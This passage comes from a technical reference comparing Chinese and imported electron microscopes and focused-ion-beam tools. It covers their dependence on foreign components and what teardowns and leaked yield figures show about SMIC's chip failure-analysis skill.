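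The university also wrote the stricter version for work on ceramics, stainless steel, aluminium alloys and hard alloys, not chips. Only the looser version lists semiconductors. A metals laboratory seldom needs a 0.6-nanometre electron image. The limits on sample height, weight and stage accuracy match Thermo Fisher's description of the Scios 3, so the requirements were most likely based on a Thermo Fisher data sheet. They are therefore better evidence of an established supplier's advantage than of what the DB550 can't do.

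### Three nanometres by which method

Thermo Fisher Scientific gives the ion beam resolution of its Helios 6 HD as 4.0 nanometres by a statistical method and 2.5 nanometres by a "selective edge" method, which presumably measures the sharpest edges in an image instead of averaging over many. CIQTEK quotes 3 nanometres for the DB550 without naming a method. The DB550's beam is finer than the Helios 6 HD's if CIQTEK averaged over many edges, but coarser if it selected the sharpest ones.

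Buyers can also confuse the two methods. The stricter Fujian version requires 2.5 nanometres by the statistical method, which the Helios 6 HD would not meet. Whoever wrote it probably put the number from one method under the name of the other.

All these figures are for a 30,000-volt beam, but engineers finish a lamella at a much lower voltage. At 500 volts, the Helios 6 HD's ion beam has a resolution of 500 nanometres, 125 times coarser than at full voltage when measured the same way. CIQTEK publishes no ion-beam resolution for low voltages, so its data sheet doesn't cover the finishing step, which largely determines how clean the slice is.

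The electron beam also matters at this step, because the operator watches the slice to know when to stop. Slow electrons don't penetrate far, so they show the face of the slice and not what lies behind it. At 1,000 volts, the DB550 resolves 1.6 nanometres. The Helios 6 HD resolves 0.7 nanometres at its best working distance and 1.2 nanometres where its two beams cross. CIQTEK doesn't give the working distance for its figure, so the DB550's image could be a third coarser than the Helios's or more than twice as coarse.

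### Transmission microscopes beyond the headline

The TEM-F200 would satisfy the Henan buyer on information resolution and narrowly miss on point resolution. Point resolution depends on the main lens and is approximately

*d* = 0.66 × ⁴√(*C*λ³)

where λ is the wavelength of the electrons, 0.0025 nanometres at 200,000 volts, and *C* is the lens's spherical aberration, which measures how much too strongly it bends electrons that pass far from its centre. CIQTEK's 0.25 nanometres corresponds to an aberration of about 1.3 millimetres, and the 0.23 in the tender to about 0.9. Henan Government Procurement set a limit of 1.0 millimetre, so the TEM-F200 would probably fail that demand too. This needn't mean that CIQTEK makes poor lenses. A lens with a wider gap has more aberration but leaves more room to tilt the slice and to place detectors beside it, and CIQTEK may have preferred the room.

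Bioland lists an information resolution of 0.23 nanometres for its microscope. The Henan buyer wanted 0.23 nanometres as a point resolution, with an information resolution about twice as fine. According to Global Times, the TH-F120C's voltage is stable to 2 parts per million per hour. The Henan limit for the 200,000-volt TEM is 1 part per million per minute, which is 30 times that rate. The two figures may not be comparable, because the tender limits the full swing of the voltage within a minute, including rapid flicker, while an hourly figure may describe only slow drift.

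Chip laboratories often care more about scanning mode than about either headline figure. In this mode, heavier atoms appear brighter, so metal stands out from silicon, and detectors can identify the elements at each spot as the beam moves. The imported Talos resolves 0.16 nanometres in scanning mode and has built-in X-ray detectors. CIQTEK's launch figures for the TEM-F200 did not include scanning resolution. Its chairman, He Yu, told 吴 that the microscope can support composition analysis with suitable accessories, so it is unclear how much of this capability comes with the machine.

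The speed of element analysis depends on how many X-rays the detectors catch. The Henan buyer wanted detectors that cover 1.7 steradians, about 14 percent of all directions. A small detector covering 0.3 steradians would take almost six times as long to make the same map. If the beam drifts at the tender's limit of 1 nanometre a minute, it moves 10 nanometres during a ten-minute map, more than the width of a transistor's fin. Software can correct steady drift, but faster detectors and a steadier machine leave less to correct. Neither CIQTEK nor Bioland gave a drift figure at its launch.

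No Chinese company is known to sell an aberration-corrected 300,000-volt TEM. How much this matters depends on the task. A factory developing gate films a few atoms thick can benefit from every improvement in resolution towards 0.05 nanometres. But a TEM that actually achieves 0.1 nanometres is more than sharp enough to find most faults or study the layout of a security circuit, since neighbouring atoms in silicon are about 0.24 nanometres apart and a broken contact is many times larger.

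### Samples per day and hours out of service

Thermo Fisher increasingly sells its dual-beams on speed, since a faster laboratory can examine more suspect transistors and learn more from each batch of chips. Thermo Fisher Scientific's note describes a demonstration on an Apple phone processor of the 7-nanometre generation. The operator marks where to cut, with nine places marked in the example on screen. The software then carries out the whole lift-out, sharpening the needle if necessary, and thins each sample to about 100 nanometres. Further low-voltage steps can thin it to about 35 nanometres. A person still did the final polishing in this demonstration.

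A more automated model needs no such help, at least on some chips. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Helios 6 HXS FIB-SEM* advertises lamellae thinner than 20 nanometres, with success rates above 95 percent for welding the sample to its holder and above 90 percent for thinning it. If failures at the two steps are independent, about 17 out of 20 samples would survive both. The company measured these rates on "a selected group of devices", so they would probably be lower on an unfamiliar chip.

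Automation can raise output even if the beam cuts no faster. If each lamella takes two hours, an operator finishes four in an eight-hour shift, while a machine running unattended for 20 hours attempts ten and, at the rates above, completes eight or nine. The automatic functions CIQTEK lists for the DB550 adjust brightness, contrast and focus and correct a distorted beam. They save the operator some effort, but the operator still has to guide the cut. CIQTEK may have added more automatic functions since it printed the brochure.

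Imported TEMs have a similar advantage. According to Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Talos (S)TEM 材料科学应用*, software makes all the daily adjustments on a Talos, so beginners need less training and many people can share one machine more easily.

Breakdowns also limit output. At the rate estimated earlier for Wintech's FIBs, about 4,100 hours a year, a week out of service means losing nearly 80 hours of work. The Henan buyer required at least five years of warranty, a reply to any fault report within 12 hours, an on-site repair within 48 hours if remote help failed, and a spare electron source for the 200,000-volt TEM, held ready at the factory.

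Terms like these could favour a Chinese maker, which has engineers and parts in the country and needs no American licence to serve a listed customer. Thermo Fisher advertises 1,000 service staff worldwide and offers uptime targets as a paid option. Neither Thermo Fisher nor CIQTEK publishes how often its machines fail, and CIQTEK's dual-beams and TEMs are too new to show how reliable they will be in their tenth year.

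### What buyers and users have shown

Chinese buyers accept domestic SEMs, since CIQTEK sold more of them through public tenders in 2025 than any other Chinese brand. There is little comparable evidence for dual-beams and TEMs, and no award notice is known in which a Chinese model of either type beat an import or lost to one. Such notices probably exist, since public buyers publish awards, so the lack of known examples does not mean that CIQTEK never wins.

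Westlake University bought imported dual-beams in August 2022, January 2023 and November 2024, but these purchases are weak evidence against CIQTEK's DB550, because the university may never have had to choose between CIQTEK and a foreign supplier. There is no evidence that CIQTEK had a dual-beam on sale before 2024. The November 2024 machine is a Helios 5 Hydra CX, which uses plasma ion sources, and CIQTEK isn't known to make a plasma FIB.

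The known users of the DB550 have connections with its maker. One is at the joint laboratory of CIQTEK and the University of Science and Technology of China, which CIQTEK describes as focusing on the mechanics of materials, small-scale fabrication and new experimental methods, not on chips. Another is at GSEM in South Korea. CIQTEK reports that staff there were enthusiastic during training, but this is little evidence of how satisfied they will be after a year of use and repairs. CIQTEK (2026) claims more than 1,000 customers and 12 application centres, but these totals cover its spectrometers and gas-adsorption analysers as well as its microscopes.

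Chip factories and analysis laboratories have said almost nothing in public about which tools they trust. The closest evidence is Huiran Microelectronics' admission that its wafer-measuring SEMs run at mature factories while it is still only in talks with advanced ones, but Huiran is the seller, and its SEMs are a different kind of machine. At the launch of the TEM-F200, an official of an instrument industry association told 吴 that 200,000-volt TEMs can be used for chip failure analysis. That is true of any maker's 200,000-volt TEM, so it is far weaker evidence for the TEM-F200 than an account from a named chip laboratory that had tried it.

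An independent comparison would not be expensive. A lamella normally survives imaging, so a laboratory could image the same slice in a TEM-F200 and then a Talos, and compare the images, the element maps and the time each took. No such test is known to have been published, and user surveys covering Chinese dual-beams or TEMs are equally hard to find. For now, anyone judging the gap between Chinese and imported tools has to rely on figures from the companies selling them.

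### Closing or persisting

The dates suggest that the gap is closing fast. Less than three years after Bioland's first TEM, CIQTEK launched one with an information resolution that a buyer would accept in an imported one. The DB550 matches the resolution of a dual-beam that a well-funded university bought new in 2022, and the ion current of one that Thermo Fisher still sells.

Foreign makers now compete mainly on speed and automation. ZEISS promotes its Crossbeam 550 for preparing lamellae from stored recipes, and offers a laser that removes about a million cubic micrometres a second, compared with some tens for a gallium beam. SEMICON Taiwan's *Accelerating Semiconductor Yield with the Thermo Scientific Helios MX1 PFIB SEM* describes a plasma machine that cuts into and measures whole wafers automatically. No comparable Chinese product is known. This suggests that Chinese makers are catching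 up on specifications that the leading makers no longer try hard to improve.

Both views fit the evidence because they concern different customers. A factory that must explain dozens of faults a day needs the automation, element maps and steady service that imported tools offer, and would lose a lot by switching to Chinese ones. A state laboratory studying one AI chip can work slowly, so if the DB550 and the TEM-F200 perform as advertised, they would probably be adequate for much of its imaging. The main doubt is still how thin a slice the DB550 can cut.

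Only a few of these figures allow an estimate of the lag in years. CIQTEK showed the DB550 in October 2024, 26 months after Westlake bought a Zeiss Crossbeam 350 with the same resolution. The lag is at least two years and probably longer, because Zeiss was presumably selling the Crossbeam 350 before Westlake bought one, and the Auriga at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, from an older Zeiss line, has similar resolution. The DB550's ion current is still lower than the Crossbeam 350's.

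For 200,000-volt TEMs, the Henan buyer expected an information resolution of 0.12 nanometres in November 2023, almost three years before CIQTEK launched a machine with a finer one. That gap is again a minimum, and it covers only information resolution. Estimating the gap for the whole instrument would also require the TEM-F200's scanning resolution, drift and speed of element analysis.

Aberration-corrected TEMs, plasma FIBs and fully automatic lamella preparation have no known Chinese equivalent, so only China's minimum lag in them can be estimated. For corrected TEMs, the lag is at least three years, counting from the Henan tender, and this minimum will grow until a Chinese maker sells one.

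## Foreign components inside Chinese microscopes, from supply-chain disclosures

A Chinese-branded microscope can still depend on a foreign part that costs a small fraction of the microscope's price. There is some evidence of a Chinese source for most parts, but it comes mainly from the makers' own claims. The evidence is weakest for the small parts that produce the electrons and ions, and the machine cannot work without these parts.

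### The parts

No public ranking of suppliers is known for most of these parts, so the table lists well-known foreign companies without market shares.

| Part | What it does | Well-known foreign suppliers | Evidence of a Chinese source | Effect of a weaker part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron emitter | Produces the electrons | Denka (Japan), Thermo Fisher (US) | Huiran and Bioland claim their own electron guns | Coarser, dimmer image |
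| Ion source | Produces the ions in a FIB | Thermo Fisher (US), Orsay Physics (France) | CIQTEK makes the column; source unclear | Uneven cuts, more frequent replacement |
| High-voltage supply | Accelerates the beam | Spellman (US), Matsusada (Japan) | Bioland's claim; a state-funded project | Blur |
| Lenses and their current supplies | Focus the beam | Mostly the microscope makers themselves | Claims by Huiran and Bioland | Blur, shifting focus |
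| Vacuum pumps | Remove the air | Edwards (UK), Pfeiffer (Germany), Agilent (US) | KYKY sells pumps | Vibration, shorter emitter life |
| Stage and piezo drives | Move the sample and needles | Physik Instrumente, SmarAct (Germany) | CIQTEK's manipulator, Bioland's stage | Drift, misplaced cuts |
| Detectors and cameras | Record the electrons | Hamamatsu (Japan), Gatan (US) | Bioland's camera | Noisier or slower images |
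| Element-analysis attachment | Identifies elements from their X-rays | Oxford Instruments (UK), Bruker (US and Germany) | None known | Slow or missing element maps |
| Aberration corrector | Cancels blur from the lenses | CEOS (Germany), JEOL (Japan) | None known on sale | No atomic detail near 0.05 nanometres |
| Control electronics | Steer the beam and digitise the signal | AMD, Analog Devices (US) | Chinese boards, but the origin of their chips is unclear | Noise, slower scanning |
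| Software | Runs the microscope | The microscope makers, Microsoft (US) | CIQTEK, Huiran and Bioland write their own | More manual work |

The emitter is the clearest example of how a substitute part can reduce a microscope's performance. A field-emission source pulls electrons from a very sharp tip, which gives a much brighter beam from a smaller spot than a heated tungsten filament. In a 2026 tender, the Institute of Plasma Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sought a tungsten-filament SEM with a resolution of 3 nanometres at 30,000 volts and 8 nanometres at 3,000. CIQTEK's DB550, which has a field-emission source, resolves 1.6 nanometres at 1,000 volts, even though lower voltages make sharp images harder to get.

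The institute wants to study dust and deposits from the wall of a fusion experiment. The particles are mostly hundreds of nanometres across or larger, so a filament is good enough. A maker that lost its supply of field-emission tips could still sell microscopes to customers like this one, but not for work on single transistors in a modern processor.

A weaker power supply does more gradual damage. Electrons of different energies focus at different distances, just as ions do, so any flicker in the beam voltage or the lens current blurs a TEM image. The finest detail that survives this blur is approximately

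*d* = 1.25 × √(λ*Ks*), with *s* = √(*v*² + (2*i*)² + *e*²)

where λ is the electrons' wavelength and *K* measures how strongly the lens's focus depends on energy. The other letters are fractional variations: *v* in the voltage, *i* in the lens current and *e* in the energy with which electrons leave the emitter. The current counts double because a magnetic lens's strength depends on its square.

For a 200,000-volt TEM with a *K* of 1.4 millimetres, an energy variation of 1.5 parts per million, and flicker of 1 part per million in each supply, the formula gives 0.12 nanometres, the information resolution of the imported Talos. If a substitute high-voltage supply flickered five times as much, the result would be 0.18 nanometres. The microscope would no longer reach 0.12 nanometres, but it could still show a broken contact.

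### Supplier dependence in listing documents

Companies that sell shares in Shanghai have to describe their main purchases, largest suppliers and business risks, so CIQTEK's prospectus is the obvious place to check how much the company buys abroad. CIQTEK published the prospectus on the exchange's website in July 2026, according to its notice to investors. No press account of the listing is known to give the imported share of CIQTEK's parts.

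Supplier tables can also miss foreign manufacturers. They usually list only the five largest suppliers, and an emitter may cost too little for its maker to be among them. They can also list the Chinese trading company that imported a part instead of the part's manufacturer.

Figures are available for a similar dependence at Aifusi (埃福思科技), a Changsha company that makes a different kind of ion-beam machine. Its machines polish very precise lenses and mirrors, and some of them use ion beams to do it. The listed company Jiemei wants to buy Aifusi, and in 2026 the Shenzhen exchange asked about Aifusi's foreign purchases (Jiemei Technology [洁美科技], 2026, *发行股份购买资产并募集配套资金申请的审核问询函的回复*).

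Aifusi bought ion sources and related components from its main German supplier in all three reporting periods.

| Reporting period | German purchases (million yuan) | Share of raw-material purchases | Implied total (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.3 | 18.8% | 38.9 |
| Second | 16.0 | 25.3% | 63.4 |
| Third | 6.7 | 34.7% | 19.4 |

The share nearly doubled, although the amount fell in the third period, which may have been shorter than the others. In the same document, Jiemei describes Aifusi's technology as a successful replacement for imports, which can be true of the finished machine even though its ion source comes from Germany.

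Aifusi's gross margin is about 66 percent, so its total production costs are about a third of its revenue. The German parts therefore probably account for about a tenth of a machine's price or less, but a polishing machine can't polish with ions without its ion source.

The exchange asked how important the imported materials were, whether Aifusi could buy them elsewhere, how much the alternatives differed in performance, and how stable the supply was. An investor could usefully ask CIQTEK the same questions about the DB550. Aifusi's percentages don't apply to the DB550, because a polishing machine uses a much broader beam than a FIB and needs a different kind of source.

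### What "95 percent domestic" can mean

Huiran makes the strongest claim about the domestic content of a whole microscope. According to the promotional article on 中华网, its F6000 is more than 95 percent domestic, and Huiran developed the electron gun and magnetic lenses itself. The article doesn't explain how the percentage was calculated.

The Chinese term 国产化率 (localisation rate) has two meanings. In the Huiran article, it means the share of one machine that is Chinese. 集微网 uses it for the share of a market that Chinese companies supply, and reports that CD-SEMs have the second-lowest rate of any chip-making equipment, after lithography machines. A microscope could be 95 percent domestic by the first definition even if Chinese companies supplied very little of the microscope market.

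Even in the first sense, the result depends on whether one counts parts, cost or functions. Suppose an SEM has 100 purchased parts that together cost 1 million yuan, and five of them are foreign. These numbers are invented but realistic in proportion.

| Part | Number | Cost (yuan) | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field-emission tip | 1 | 60,000 | Imported |
| High-voltage supply | 1 | 90,000 | Imported |
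| Vacuum pump | 1 | 50,000 | Imported |
| Electron detector | 1 | 40,000 | Imported |
| Control board | 1 | 60,000 | Imported |
| Frame, chamber, lenses, stage, cables and the rest | 95 | 700,000 | Chinese |

This microscope is 95 percent domestic by number of parts and 70 percent by cost. It has roughly eight functions: producing electrons, accelerating them, focusing them, keeping a vacuum, moving the sample, detecting the signal, controlling the scan and displaying the image. Five of these need an imported part, so the microscope is 38 percent domestic by function. Replacing every foreign part except the tip would raise the domestic share to 99 percent by number of parts and 94 percent by cost, but the microscope still couldn't produce an image without the imported tip.

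The maker can also choose whether to count whole assemblies or the parts inside them. A control board assembled in Suzhou is a Chinese part if the maker counts boards, but may be mostly American if it counts the chips on the board. Counting screws and brackets as separate parts, rather than together as one frame, raises the domestic percentage.

Wang Zhigang of Huiran Microelectronics was more cautious than the article. In August 2026 he told 集微网 that Chinese suppliers still had to improve the performance, reliability and lifetime of key parts. He was discussing machines for chip factories, where the demands are higher, but his company also lists a dual-beam system among its products, so the remark probably applies to its ion-beam work as well. A microscope can have a high share of domestic parts that wear out quickly, and a failure-analysis laboratory would care more about how long the parts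 last than where they were made.

### Declarations for government buyers

Public procurement should eventually produce better numbers on Chinese-made content, because the government has chosen to measure it by cost. The standard supplier declaration, as seen in a Shanghai bidder's form for art-room equipment, has three tests: Chinese-made components must reach a required share of component cost, certain key components must come from China, and certain key production steps must take place there. The bidder named the factories but left the placeholders for all three tests unfilled, which is understandable because the government has not yet set the shares for most products.

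The second test matters most for microscopes. If the finance ministry named the emitter as a key component of an SEM, a maker couldn't offset an imported emitter by using Chinese-made minor parts such as brackets. No list of key components for electron microscopes is known.

Another bidder did give a percentage. In a declaration for what appears to be a chip-making classroom in Shanghai, the bidder states that Chinese components account for at least 80 percent of component cost. It applies this figure in a single sentence to 19 kinds of product from one company in Zhengzhou, including ovens, pipettes, vacuum pumps and a probe station. Probably no one calculated the share for each product. The bidder may have taken the number from the separate 80 percent rule for mixed bids.

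The declaration gives the Zhengzhou company's factory address as a unit on the 26th floor. That would be an odd place to make ovens and vacuum pumps, so it may be a sales office. Anyone who uses these declarations to count Chinese-made microscopes, as suggested earlier, should also check the addresses.

### Bioland's own components

According to the research team, Bioland developed all the critical components of the TH-F120C itself, though it gives no percentage for domestic content. The components listed in Global Times include the field-emission gun, the high-voltage supply, the current source for the lenses, the camera, the cryogenic sample system and the control software.

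This list is more informative than Huiran's figure because a reader can see what is missing. It doesn't mention vacuum pumps, or the chips inside the camera and the power supplies. An electron gun also includes the electrodes, insulators and vacuum chamber around the emitter tip, and a laboratory could design all of these and still buy the tip.

Parts described as "in-house" may come from more than one organisation, since Bioland had two partners on the project. CIQTEK also offers what is probably a version of Bioland's earlier TEM, and it is unclear whether CIQTEK or Bioland makes the parts.

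The published stability figures are at least consistent with each other. The lens current drifts by no more than 1 part per million an hour, half the figure for the voltage. Because focus is twice as sensitive to a fractional change in current as to one in voltage, the two supplies would shift it by about the same amount, which is what a sensible designer would aim for. With the value of *K* used above, each shift would be about 3 nanometres an hour, too small to matter in routine work. Rapid fluctuations in either supply would matter more, but Bioland hasn't published a figure for them.

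The software runs on Huawei's HarmonyOS, which removes the dependence on a foreign operating system. The operating system was probably among the easier parts to replace. An existing microscope keeps working if a software company stops selling licences, though it may lose updates and repairs.

### When supplies stop

Global Times also reports that Bioland's team faced foreign technology restrictions and had limited access to key imported components. The team responded by rebuilding its development chain and repeatedly revising the electron source and optics. The article doesn't identify any part, supplier or date, so it is unclear whether a government refused a licence, a company declined to sell, or the team only expected difficulty buying parts. No refusal is known to have ended a Chinese microscope project.

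The best-documented cut-off concerns dilution refrigerators rather than microscopes. These refrigerators cool quantum-computing chips to a tiny fraction of a degree above absolute zero. Hexin, a Guangzhou instrument company, wants to buy a Chinese maker of such equipment, and the Shanghai exchange asked why the maker's sales had grown so fast. Hexin's accountants, Grant Thornton's Chinese firm (致同会计师事务所, 2026), reviewed the answer in *审核问询函中有关财务会计问题的回复之核查意见*.

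China imported 60 dilution refrigerators in 2021 and 53 in 2022. In 2023 foreign suppliers won tenders for only four, and in 2024 imports stopped. The drop in 2023 may be exaggerated, because the 2021 and 2022 figures count imports while the 2023 figure counts only public tenders. The United States added these refrigerators to its control list in September 2024, the same month as the chip-imaging SEMs, after sales had already collapsed.

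The two main foreign suppliers are Bluefors, which is Finnish, and Oxford Instruments, which is British. Tender records show no sales by either in China since 2024. Oxford Instruments cancelled £13.3 million of orders from the previous year and ended its quantum business in China after Britain changed its export-licensing policy. It is also one of the best-known makers of X-ray detectors for electron microscopes. There is no sign that it stopped selling those in China, but its exit from the quantum market shows how quickly a supplier outside the United States can stop selling there.

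Chinese companies now supply nearly all of this equipment in China, according to the same filing. The maker that Hexin wants to buy increased its revenue from 25 million yuan in the first reporting period to 74 million in the second and 71 million in the third. Judging by its average prices, it sold two complete systems in the first period, four in the second and seven in the third. Other Chinese companies compete with it, but its output is far below the 60 machines China once imported in a year. Its average price per system fell from 6.0 million to 3.9 million yuan, so scarcity evidently gave it only limited power over prices.

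This is somewhat encouraging for Chinese microscope makers. The cut-off opened a market that Chinese refrigerator makers had struggled to win from imports, and they filled at least part of it within about two years. But the sales figures don't show whether their refrigerators perform as well or last as long. The maker also benefits if the exchange and Hexin's shareholders believe foreign competitors have gone for good, because its growth then looks sustainable.

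### Which missing part would matter first

Ion sources would probably run out first. A DB550 used as heavily as Wintech's FIBs could need four a year. If a maker built 30 dual-beams a year and its customers already had 60, it would need 30 sources a year for the new machines and up to 240 for the old ones. At that rate, a stock of 270 would last one year. If the maker kept the whole stock for new machines, it could continue production for nine years, but its customers' FIBs would stop working within months.

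Large users could protect themselves cheaply by stockpiling the sources, which are small enough to keep in a cupboard. Twenty would last a laboratory with one heavily used dual-beam five years, if they keep well in storage. No Chinese microscope maker is known to have published how many spare emitters or ion sources it holds.

The next concern is field-emission tips, which commonly last a year or more. Existing microscopes would therefore fail more slowly, but production of field-emission SEMs, dual-beams and TEMs would stop when the stock of tips ran out. A missing high-voltage supply, detector or control board would also stop production, though most machines already in use would keep working for years. Pumps are a smaller concern because China makes them. A microscope can still produce images without an element-analysis attachment. The lack of a Chinese corrector affects only future products.

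If only the United States refused to supply parts, Chinese microscope makers would still have alternatives for nearly every part in the table. Switching might be slow, because a maker has to redesign and retest its column around a different tip or power supply, and US rules can also apply to some foreign products. Companies in China have an incentive to do this work before they are forced to. The United States put 22 Chinese quantum research bodies and companies on the Entity List on a single day in May 2024, according to the accountants' review. CIQTEK has a quantum business alongside its microscopes, and American parts are a risk for any company in the quantum field, whether or not a Chinese replacement exists.

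Joint action by the United States, Japan and a few European countries would be much harder to work around, as the refrigerator case shows. The supply of emitters is especially vulnerable because few companies make good ones. Some possible suppliers also compete with Chinese microscope makers or have ties to companies that do. Thermo Fisher makes sources for its own machines, and Orsay Physics has long been linked with Tescan. They could refuse to supply a Chinese competitor for commercial reasons, even if no government asked them to.

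## Chip teardowns and yield reports as evidence of failure-analysis skill at SMIC and Huawei

A chip factory usually has to find out why its chips fail before it can make more good ones, so its chips and yields provide some evidence of how well its engineers use their microscopes, which a count of the microscopes doesn't show. SMIC makes Huawei's phone processors and some of the dies (single pieces of silicon) in Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Outside laboratories have taken several of these chips apart, and journalists, banks and researchers have published estimates of SMIC's yield. The teardowns are good evidence that SMIC's engineers can analyse structures almost as fine as those in Nvidia's H100, but the yield estimates are much weaker evidence of their skill.

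### How a factory raises its yield

Most large chips fail when a factory starts using a new process. Engineers raise the yield through a repeated cycle called yield learning. They test finished wafers, map the failures, and choose a few bad chips to study. If they find a gap in a copper connection, for example, they work out which of several hundred production steps caused it, change that step, and process more wafers to see if the gap has gone. Each cycle is slow because a wafer can take around three months to pass through an advanced factory. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that engineers at a factory with higher output learn faster because they have more results to study.

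The simplest formula for yield assumes that fatal defects fall on the wafer at random:

*Y* = exp(−*AD*)

where *Y* is the share of dies that work, *A* is the area of a die and *D* is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. The average die has *AD* defects, and exp(−*AD*) is the probability that a die has none.

The main die of the Ascend 910B has an area of 6.66 square centimetres. At 0.24 fatal defects per square centimetre, the average die has 1.6 defects and 20 percent of dies have none. At 0.14, the average die has 0.93 defects and 39 percent have none. CSIS estimates that about 80 of these dies fit on a wafer, so each wafer would produce about 16 good dies at the higher defect density and 31 at the lower.

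| Die | Area (cm²) | Yield at 0.24 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.14 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030, a phone processor | 1.4 | 71% | 82% |
| Ascend 950, one of two main dies | 4.0 | 38% | 57% |
| Ascend 910B | 6.66 | 20% | 39% |

The whole wafer would have about 170 fatal defects at the higher density and 100 at the lower one, so the factory has to eliminate about 40 percent of them to double its Ascend yield. Inspection machines can spot some defects from above during production, but finding a gap buried under several layers of metal usually requires the probing, cutting and imaging described at the start of this reference. A large, sustained rise in yield is therefore hard to explain without competent failure analysis.

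Yield can also rise for reasons other than failure analysis. A cleaner or better-aligned machine may cause fewer defects. Designers can make the die smaller, or switch off a few faulty cores and sell the chip as a slower model. The formula is also approximate. Real defects tend to cluster on the same dies, which leaves more dies with none, so actual yields are often higher than the formula predicts.

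### What the teardowns found

TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart for paying customers, examined Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone in September 2023. It found that SMIC had made the phone's Kirin 9000S processor with N+2, the second version of its 7-nanometre process. This surprised many observers, because export controls had kept the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, out of China. In *China AI and Semiconductors Rise*, the research company SemiAnalysis said it thought N+2 was better than most people in the West realised and had a good yield. But it compared performance and power consumption, which are poor guides to how many chips the factory threw away.

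Two more Kirin processors used N+2. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (December 2025) identified a newer process, N+3, in the Kirin 9030. N+3 was denser than N+2 but much less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

The most detailed public measurements came in June 2026 from a new SemiAnalysis laboratory. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) compares the Kirin 9030 with a cheaper phone chip that TSMC made with its N6 process.

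| Measurement (nanometres) | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing of transistor gates | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Height of a basic logic cell | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Spacing of the finest wires | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |

N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than N6. Without EUV, SMIC has to form the finest wires in several stages. It prints a line, coats the line's sides to make two thinner lines, and repeats the process to make four. Each extra stage raises the cost and creates another chance of misalignment. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that N+3 is less mature than N6, and their images show that the trenches for the finest wires narrow noticeably towards the bottom.

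SMIC's engineers must have looked at many such cross-sections too. Optical instruments can monitor the shape of a trench during production, but engineers need TEM images to check those instruments. Somebody working for SMIC therefore had to cut lamellae thin enough to show wires about 20 nanometres wide, and keep doing so as the process changed. SMIC could have sent some of this work to a commercial laboratory such as Wintech, but that would also be evidence of skill in China.

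TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* has since reconstructed the sequence of production steps and the complete set of lithography masks. Analysts can't determine the yield from it, because the chips on sale have already passed SMIC's tests. A flawless Kirin 9030 could come from a batch in which only one chip in ten was good, or from one in which nine in ten were.

### Published yields for Ascend chips

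Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes its yields, and most of the available figures are second-hand. Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) repeats a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, and TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) repeats a *Financial Times* story. CSIS relied on its own unnamed source. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) took an estimate by Vijay Rakesh of the bank Mizuho from Wccftech's *Huawei Will Likely Sell Over 700,000 Units of Its Ascend 910 Series*. According to Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, the Morgan Stanley figures come from an extract posted on social media.

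| Published | Chip | Yield | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Ascend 910C | About 20% | Trivium China |
| November 2024 | Ascend 910B | 50% | Trivium China |
| February 2025 | Huawei's latest AI chips | Nearly 40%, up from 20% a year earlier | TrendForce |
| March 2025 | Ascend 910B die | About 20% | CSIS |
| May 2025 | Ascend 910 series | About 30% | Wccftech |
| 2025 | Ascend 910B | 30%, with 70% forecast by 2027 | Zafar |

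Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of yield. CSIS counts only dies without any defect that hurts performance. It adds that an unknown share of the rest work at reduced performance, though few customers want them. If a fifth of all dies worked at reduced performance, the same wafer could have a yield of 20 or 40 percent, depending on whether those dies were counted.

The 910C contains two 910B dies, and joining them in one package causes further losses. CSIS reports that about 75 percent of 910Cs survive this step. If Huawei paired dies without testing them first, a die yield of 50 percent would give a 910C yield of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 19 percent. Manufacturers normally test dies first, so the close match with the reported 20 percent may be a coincidence. Even so, sources describing different stages of production could give very different yields for the same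 chips.

Only the *Financial Times* figure describes a rise that had already happened. If the die size and the definition of yield stayed the same, going from 20 to 40 percent in a year would mean that SMIC cut its defect density from 0.24 to 0.14 per square centimetre, which is plausible for a young process. But CSIS was still reporting 20 percent a month later, so the evidence for the rise depends on a single leak. Morgan Stanley's forecast of a rise from 30 to 70 percent in two years is more demanding, since SMIC would have to eliminate about 70 percent of its remaining fatal defects.

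For N+3, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts low yields on large AI chips because the process is new and doesn't use EUV. Huawei seems to have responded by making the dies smaller. According to the research group Epoch AI, the Ascend 950 has two main dies of about 400 square millimetres each, compared with about 665 for each die in the 910C. At 0.24 defects per square centimetre, this change alone would raise the yield from 20 to 38 percent. A better yield for the 950 would therefore not show that SMIC had become better at finding faults.

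### Dies that came from TSMC

A more serious problem is that SMIC didn't make all of the Ascend dies. TechInsights found TSMC dies in several 910Cs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Notebookcheck reports TSMC's reply that TechInsights had analysed the same die in October 2024, and that TSMC had since stopped making and selling the chips that reached Huawei. Huawei had obtained the dies through shell companies. CSIS puts the total at more than 2 million, while *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) puts it at 2.9 million.

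The higher number would have been enough for every Ascend chip shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues, who also write for SemiAnalysis, estimate shipments of 507,000 chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If each 910C has two main dies and each of the other chips has one, the total is about 2 million dies, or 2.6 million if a quarter were lost in packaging. Patel and colleagues think SMIC made some of them, but shipments in those years are not evidence of its yield.

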